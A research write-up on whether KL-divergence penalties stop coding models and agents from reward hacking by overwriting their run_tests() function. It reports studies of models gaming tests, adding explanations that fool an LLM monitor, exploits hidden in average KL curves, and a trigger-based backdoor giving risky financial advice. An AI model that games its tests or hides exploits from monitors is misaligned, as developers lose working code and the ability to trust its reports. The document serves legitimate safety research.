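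It also makes the exploit hard to see. Lambert says developers watch the KL curve during training mainly because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. With 8 prompts in each batch, as in *Tmax*, the compromised prompt would turn up in about 1 batch in 125 and raise that batch's KL by about 1.2 nats. On long agent runs, ordinary changes in wording could easily hide that increase. Developers would be more likely to notice the exploit if they recorded the highest KL on any prompt as well as the mean.

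Deployment changes the mix of prompts, so an agent's average KL can rise even though its weights haven't changed. If 1 task in 10 has the loophole among real users, instead of 1 in 1,000 in training, the same agent's average KL is 0.92 nats, a hundred times the training figure. On prompts unlike any in training, its behaviour depends on how its habits generalise, which the training figure doesn't measure.

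After deployment, the KL penalty no longer pulls the agent back toward the reference policy. It acted by changing the weights during training, and the software that serves a model to users normally runs only the finished model. To enforce a limit in deployment, the developer would have to run the reference alongside the agent and restrict the agent's output as it writes. *Anchored Decoding* does this to reduce copyright risk. Doing the same for an agent would limit how far it could diverge from the reference, provided the developer counted the KL over the whole run, including every tool call. It would roughly double the computation if the reference were the same size as the agent.

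### A penalty on unrelated prompts

Developers can also compute the penalty on prompts unrelated to the task, to prevent the wider misbehaviour that can follow when a model learns to cheat. A penalty computed only on coding prompts doesn't measure changes in how the model answers medical questions.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the reference gives harmful medical advice in 1 answer in 10,000, and that after training on a coding task with a loophole the model does so in 1 answer in 5. The KL on each medical prompt is then at least 1.34 nats. If training includes such prompts and penalises the KL there, even a small β works against the change, because harmful advice earns no reward to offset the penalty. The model can still learn the coding task.

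The model can still exploit the coding task, because a KL penalty on unrelated prompts only limits how far misbehaviour spreads. The penalty may even teach the model to behave well in ordinary conversation and cheat when it sees a test suite. Ordinary conversation would then reveal nothing about how it behaves as an agent. The penalty also covers only the kinds of prompt that the developers thought to include.

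### What developers have disclosed about deployed agents

No developer appears to have said publicly whether an agent caught exploiting tasks in deployment in 2026 had been trained with a penalty for diverging from a reference model. The nearest case on record is the reward hacking Xiaomi reported in MiMo-V2.6, which happened during development.

Incidents with deployed agents are therefore no evidence for or against KL regularization. For them to count as evidence, a developer would need to publish the reference model, β, the estimator and its placement, and the KL of whole runs on the kind of task where the agent cheated. Saying that training "used KL regularization" would not be enough, because K1 in the loss fits that description and has no effect on average.

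## How did the penalty perform in experiments with coding models?

In experiments on small coding models, a weak KL penalty did not stop the models from overwriting their tests. A penalty 50 times stronger did, but the models then learned little else. Of two newer variants, one applies the penalty to the model's answers under another prompt and the other applies it to the prompt itself. Both reportedly led to almost no cheating, with little or no loss of accuracy.

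### The test bed

Most of these experiments use the setup described earlier or a close copy of it. Qwen3-4B solves medium and hard programming puzzles from the website LeetCode. The prompt mentions that run_tests() will evaluate the solution, and the model can overwrite this function by including one with the same name in its answer. Passing the tests earns 3 points and code that compiles earns another 0.5, so a wrong program with an empty test function earns the same 3.5 points as a correct one.

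In the designers' first experiment with the test bed, Qwen3-4B cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of answers before training. After 200 updates it cheated in about 79%, and in another 14% it solved the puzzle but still overwrote the test function. The designers gave the function other names in the final evaluation, such as verify_answer, so the model had learned to redefine whichever function the prompt named.

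Some baselines in reward hacking experiments include a KL penalty. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, report training with KL regularization, but Qwen3-4B still learns to overwrite its tests, agree with patients' mistaken diagnoses in a medical task, and invent facts in a biography task. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, list a coefficient of 0.001 for every run they compare, including the one labelled "no intervention". Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, call their standard run "unregularized" and list no KL coefficient for it.

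### A coefficient of 0.001

Wu and Tang trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on the LeetCode puzzles. They chose models released before developers routinely used reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, so that any cheating would come from their own training. Each run had 200 updates of 256 answers. In all five repetitions with each model, cheating emerged in three phases:

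- In roughly the first 10 updates, many answers rewrote run_tests(), but the new tests contained checks that the model's own program failed, so the rewriting earned nothing.
- From about update 10 to 25, the models mostly stopped rewriting the tests and tried to solve the puzzles, with little success.
- After about update 25, the models returned to rewriting the tests, and now replaced the checks with a line that printed a success message. This soon dominated training.

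Wu and Tang describe the first phase as failed hacking. The models may instead have been adding tests to their code, as careful programmers do. Either way, defining run_tests() was common before training, so cheating only required a small change, from a test that could fail to one that couldn't. A KL penalty gives little protection against an exploit so close to the reference policy's ordinary behaviour.

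By the end of training, Phi-4-mini cheated in 99.9% of answers and Llama in 78.9%. Phi-4-mini solved 1.2% of the test puzzles honestly, compared with 15.2% after training without the loophole, and Llama solved 1.9%, compared with 6.8%. In a smaller check on newer models, Qwen3-4B cheated in 79.0% of answers and Qwen3-8B in 75.2%.

The break-even rule predicts this outcome. At a coefficient of 0.001, an agent that always uses an exploit with a reference probability of 1 in 10,000 gains 3 points from the exploit and loses 0.009 to the penalty. Even at a reference probability of 1 in a billion, the penalty is 0.021 points.

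Cheating also depended on how often the models could earn the reward honestly. When Wu and Tang switched to easy and medium puzzles, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to cheating, while Llama, which solved fewer, did return to it. They then kept the easier puzzles but capped the number of correct answers that could contribute to each update, at values from 50 down to 10. Both models began to cheat sooner under lower caps. Wong and colleagues also found that including easier puzzles reduced cheating. These results fit the formula for the best penalised policy, in which cheating increases as honest solutions become rarer.

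Both groups combined the KL penalty with other defences. Wu and Tang identified a direction in the model's internal activations that tracked shortcut-taking, and reduced the training signal for answers that scored high on it. This cut cheating to 24.9% in Phi-4-mini and 15.1% in Llama. They kept the KL coefficient fixed, so their results don't show what a stronger penalty would have done.

Wong and colleagues penalised answers that a monitor flagged as cheating. They calculate that with a monitor that makes random errors 10% of the time, cheating earns 0.8 points on average, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt. Without the monitor, cheating earns 3.5 points, and a KL penalty of 0.001 barely changes that.

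Real monitors make systematic errors, and the model learned to exploit them. When the monitor was another language model, the share of cheats with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and these explanations made the monitor slightly less accurate. Most runs with a simple monitor still ended in cheating. The main attraction of a KL penalty is that, unlike a monitor, it doesn't have to detect an exploit to act on it.

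### A coefficient of 0.05

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in a setup very similar to Wu and Tang's, with the same rewards, learning rate, number of updates and number of answers per update. They compared standard GRPO with three alternatives. The first adds a response KL penalty, computed on the model's answers to the training prompt, with a coefficient of 0.05. The second, persona-preserving regularization, penalises drift only in the answers the model gives under its default prompt, also with a coefficient of 0.05. The third, inoculation prompting, uses no penalty, but its training prompt describes the loophole and allows the model to use it, in the hope that the model won't cheat once the permission is gone.

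The models were tested under four system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before the puzzle. One told the model it was an expert programmer, and every method except inoculation prompting used this prompt in training. The others were the default of no system prompt, a prompt calling the model a helpful assistant, and a prompt telling it not to resort to reward hacking. An answer counted as a cheat only if its program was wrong and it defined a run_tests() that passed that program.

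| Training | Accuracy, programmer prompt | Accuracy, mean of four prompts | Cheating, programmer prompt | Cheating, other three prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 39.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Standard GRPO | 45.4% ± 6.3 | 44.0% | 49.8% ± 7.8 | 41.8% to 54.7% |
| With response KL | 40.7% ± 1.8 | 40.3% | 0% | 0% |
| With default-prompt KL | 44.2% ± 3.8 | 44.2% | 0.2% ± 0.4 | 0% |
| With inoculation prompting | 39.1% ± 3.7 | 39.1% | 42.7% ± 10.4 | 23.3% to 45.1% |

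After standard GRPO, about 95% of the model's answers under the programmer prompt either solved the puzzle or cheated. The cheating carried over to the other prompts, including the one that told the model not to hack, where it cheated in 53.6% of answers.

The response KL penalty eliminated cheating but also most of the learning. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.8 points over the four prompts, compared with 4.5 points for standard GRPO and 4.7 with the default-prompt penalty. Zhao and colleagues conclude that response KL worked largely by preventing useful change.

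The evidence about cheating is much stronger than the evidence about accuracy. Cheating fell from about half of all answers to almost none, while the differences in accuracy were about as large as the variation between training runs. Under the default prompt, even standard GRPO was no more accurate than the untrained model.

A measured rate of zero also does not mean that the model never cheats. The percentages are consistent with one answer per puzzle from each of three trained models on 150 test puzzles, or 450 answers per prompt. If so, the 0.2% in the table is a single cheat. A model that produces no cheats in 450 answers could still have a true cheating rate of up to about 0.7%, which is seven times the rate measured before training.

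### Why a coefficient of 0.05 was enough

According to the formula for the best penalised policy, a coefficient of 0.05 should have been far too small to prevent cheating. If Qwen3-4B attempts the exploit in 0.09% of answers before training, a policy that always cheats has a KL divergence of at least 7.0 nats from the original model, which gives a penalty of 0.35 points at that coefficient. Cheating on a puzzle the model can't solve gains 3 points, so the coefficient would have to be about 0.43 for the penalty to cancel the gain.

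GRPO usually divides the reward gap by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but this doesn't resolve the discrepancy. If 1 answer in 16 cheats and the other 15 fail, the 3-point gain becomes 4.1. If half cheat and half fail, it becomes 2, the lowest possible value for a group with only these two outcomes. That is still nearly six times the penalty.

The formula also predicts much more honest learning than the experiment found. At a coefficient of 0.05, an extra 3 points of reward multiplies an answer's relative probability by e⁶⁰. The best policy would therefore pass almost every time on any training puzzle that the reference sometimes solves, and would pass honestly wherever the reference solves the puzzle much more often than it cheats. Accuracy could be lower on new puzzles than on training puzzles, but a rise of less than a percentage point suggests that training stopped far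 short of the optimum.

A likely explanation is that the penalty slowed the discovery of the exploit. The formula describes where training would end if it ran for long enough, but reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model writes. A run of 200 updates includes 51,200 answers, and at the starting rate of 0.09%, about 46 of them would attempt the exploit, or roughly one every four updates. If all 16 answers to a puzzle earn the same reward, GRPO has nothing to reinforce, and only the KL term acts on the model, pulling it back towards the reference. The penalty could therefore undo part of the effect of one successful cheat before the next.

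Zhao and colleagues offer a related explanation for their default-prompt penalty, that it gives reinforcement learning fewer opportunities to sample and reinforce the exploit. They did not test this directly, but the first experiments on the test bed, which used monitors as a defence, are consistent with it. Most runs either stayed honest throughout or began cheating in 40% to 60% of answers, as would happen if the outcome depended on whether a run discovered the exploit. The Countdown-Code result also fits this explanation, since a few cheats in the supervised data were enough to start habitual cheating, and with those examples the model did not have to discover the exploit itself.

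If this explanation is right, a penalty that works in a small experiment could fail in a large one. Suppose the reference uses an exploit once in a million answers. A run of 51,200 answers has about a 95% chance of never sampling it, while a run of 5 million would sample it about five times. The 0% may therefore not have lasted through a longer run with the same penalty. Wong and colleagues trained for 400 updates on the coding task to give any cheating time to develop fully.

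The result may also depend on the model. Phi-4-mini and Llama wrote their own run_tests() from the first update, so they had much less to discover than Qwen3-4B. Neither group tested a coefficient of 0.05 on Phi-4-mini or Llama.

### Penalising drift under another prompt

Zhao and colleagues based their default-prompt penalty on the idea that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it presents when given no other instructions. They propose that this persona influences the model's behaviour under every prompt. If so, training that changes the persona should change behaviour across many prompts, while training that changes only the response to an unusual prompt should have little effect elsewhere.

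The experiment covered 120 models, each trained on example answers under a fixed prompt. Before training, the internal activations produced by each training prompt were compared with those produced by the default prompt. The more these activations differed, the less the trained behaviour spread to other prompts, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

The reinforcement learning objective rewards the model's answers to puzzles under the programmer prompt, with no KL penalty, and penalises KL(π, ρ) on answers the model generates under the default prompt. Zhao and colleagues tried penalty weights of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 1. Cheating stayed at or below 0.7% with every weight, except under a prompt that described the loophole and encouraged the model to use it. Under that prompt, the model cheated in 7.6% of answers at the lowest weight and less often at higher ones.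 Larger weights mainly reduced accuracy.

This result is surprising under the programmer prompt, because the objective doesn't discourage cheating there. The policy that maximizes the objective would cheat under the programmer prompt and behave like the reference under the default prompt. The model may have avoided this because it uses the same weights for both prompts. In standard GRPO, cheating learned under one prompt spread to the other three. An update that makes cheating more likely under the programmer prompt therefore tends to do the same under the default prompt, where the penalty counteracts it.

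But a model can learn to separate the two, as Zhao and colleagues showed by directly teaching models to cheat. They trained the models on solutions written to exploit the stated tests, under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", and added a KL penalty under the default prompt. The penalty used the opposite order, KL(ρ, π). They then measured how often, on new problems, the models wrote special cases for the visible tests instead of solving the problem.

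| Model | Penalty under the default prompt | Cheating under the training prompt | Cheating under other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | No | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 74.2% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 87.9% | 87.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 86.7% | 24.5% |

The penalty greatly reduced the spread of cheating but did not reduce cheating under the training prompt. Replacing the KL computation with training on the original model's own answers under the default prompt gave similar results.

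The same penalty also limited misaligned behavior more closely to prompts containing a hidden trigger. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to give risky financial advice whenever the system prompt contained a trigger, such as a particular date or code, then asked it questions unrelated to finance. Without the penalty, the model gave misaligned answers to 28% to 49% of these questions when the trigger was absent, depending on the trigger. The penalty reduced this to 2% to 5%, while the rate with the trigger present stayed around 60% to 69%.

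A developer who uses this penalty in reinforcement learning therefore relies on the model finding the exploit too rarely to learn it. The developer should test for cheating under both the training prompt and the default prompt.

### Penalising drift on the prompt itself

*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations*, a paper listed for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes a variant called prompt KL, which applies the KL penalty only to the model's predictions on the prompt and leaves its answers unpenalised. A language model predicts the next token at every position in the text it reads, including the prompt. If the prompt reads "will be evaluated by calling a function called run_tests()", the trained model is penalised when its predictions for the words in that sentence differ from the reference's.

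According to the abstract, cheating stayed under 3% on three tasks of different sizes, whereas standard training led to cheating in up to 100% of answers. Accuracy matched or exceeded that of standard training. The abstract gives neither the coefficients nor the variation between runs.

Limiting prompt KL doesn't provide the guarantee that comes from a cap on a run's total KL. By the chain rule, a run's total KL is the sum of the divergences at the tokens the agent writes, which don't include the prompt. In principle, an agent could predict every prompt token exactly as the reference does and still overwrite the tests in every run. Any protection from limiting prompt KL therefore has to come from how the network works.

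The researchers' explanation is that learning to cheat changes how the model represents the task as it reads the prompt. They support it with two further experiments. In the first, they steered models by adjusting internal activations, and adjustments at the prompt's tokens gave a better combination of low cheating and high accuracy than adjustments at the answer's tokens. In the second, they swapped activations at the prompt's tokens between models, which could transfer cheating from one model to another or reduce it.

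Zhao and colleagues found something similar in a model trained on cheating examples. They replaced its activations at the last few prompt tokens, in one middle layer, with those from the model before that training, and cheating fell from 72% to 46%. So part of the tendency to cheat seems to be present before the model starts its response, although much of the cheating remained.

An agent also reads text during its run, such as file contents and command output. A version for agents could apply the penalty to this text too, which might help when a loophole is visible in the test file but not in the original prompt. The abstract doesn't mention agents or tools.

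### The same trade-off with other rewards

Researchers had seen the trade-off between cheating and learning before these coding experiments. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted much like stopping training early. *ODIN* (2024) reports a similar trade-off in models that learned to write longer answers because the reward model favoured length. A larger KL coefficient prevented excessive length but also kept the model closer to its supervised starting point and lowered its win score against other answers.

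More recently, Ackermann and colleagues tested the penalty on school maths problems. Answers were either checked exactly by a program or compared with the correct answer by a small language model, which scored them from 1 to 5. The models being trained learned to fool the grading model with unnecessary brackets and made-up formatting tags. The table shows the true accuracy after training two sizes of Qwen2.5.

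| Reward and model size | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check, 0.5 billion parameters | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Exact check, 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Model as judge, 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Model as judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the exact check, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points and made little difference to the larger model's. With the judge, training without the penalty cut the larger model's accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%, and adding the penalty prevented this collapse. The penalty is therefore more useful when the reward is easy to exploit, but developers often don't know in advance whether it is.

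Gradient regularization, which Ackermann and colleagues propose, did better than the KL penalty in all four cases. It discourages the model from settling where a small change in its weights would change the reward sharply, and it doesn't use a reference policy. The researchers reason that a reward model's mistakes tend to be narrow peaks, where a slightly different answer would score much lower. To estimate the sharpness, the program calculates the gradient of the reward, shifts the weights slightly in that direction, and recalculates the gradient.

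Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could favour a wrong solution if the reward around it is flat. Overwriting run_tests() may be such a case. Once the test function always reports success, almost any program earns full reward, so small changes to the answer barely affect the score. They did not test their method on code.

They also tested reference resets, which periodically replace the reference with the current model. In theory, resets are equivalent to a weaker fixed penalty, but no fixed penalty that they tried matched them when training a small model to summarise Reddit posts. A stronger reward model scored the small model's summaries higher than reference summaries in 78.1% of cases with resets and 62.2% with a fixed penalty. Resets also helped two of the three other models in this comparison and made almost no difference to the third.

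Two training methods with the same theoretical optimum can therefore produce different models, as suggested earlier. Resetting the reference is still risky when an agent can overwrite its tests, because the new reference will include any cheating the agent has learned.

Distance from the reference isn't harmful in itself. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a summarisation reward model to give lower scores to answers it might be overrating, then trained a policy against it without a KL penalty. The policy moved far from its starting distribution and still performed about as well as or better than the strongest alternatives they tested. For coding agents, the equivalent is to protect the tests, which removes the exploit without limiting what the agent can learn.

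### From single answers to long runs

These coding experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and almost all the reinforcement learning results concern one known loophole. Each model wrote a single answer, without tools. The prompt named the function the model had to overwrite to exploit the loophole, whereas an agent might have to explore a project for some time before finding a weakness.

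None of these experiments measured whether a KL penalty reduces cheating in long runs with many tool calls. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) study cheating with tool calls and long contexts in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*. They report a significant reduction with little overhead, but they achieve it by steering the model's internal activations. The *Tmax* project tried a small KL penalty on terminal agents, but the reported effects were on stability and reward.

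The trade-off between cheating and learning may worsen with length, because the penalty adds up over tokens. As a made-up example, suppose that learning to do a task well changes the model's wording by an average of 0.01 nats per token. At a coefficient of 0.05, the penalty for this change is 0.25 points over a 500-token answer but 10 points over a 20,000-token run, far more than the 3.5 points available.

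The developers would have to lower the coefficient to 0.00125 to bring the penalty on ordinary changes back to 0.25 points. The KL of the exploit doesn't grow with the length of the run, so the penalty for always using a 7-nat exploit would fall from 0.35 points to 0.009. The new coefficient would be close to the 0.001 at which Wu and Tang's models learned to cheat.
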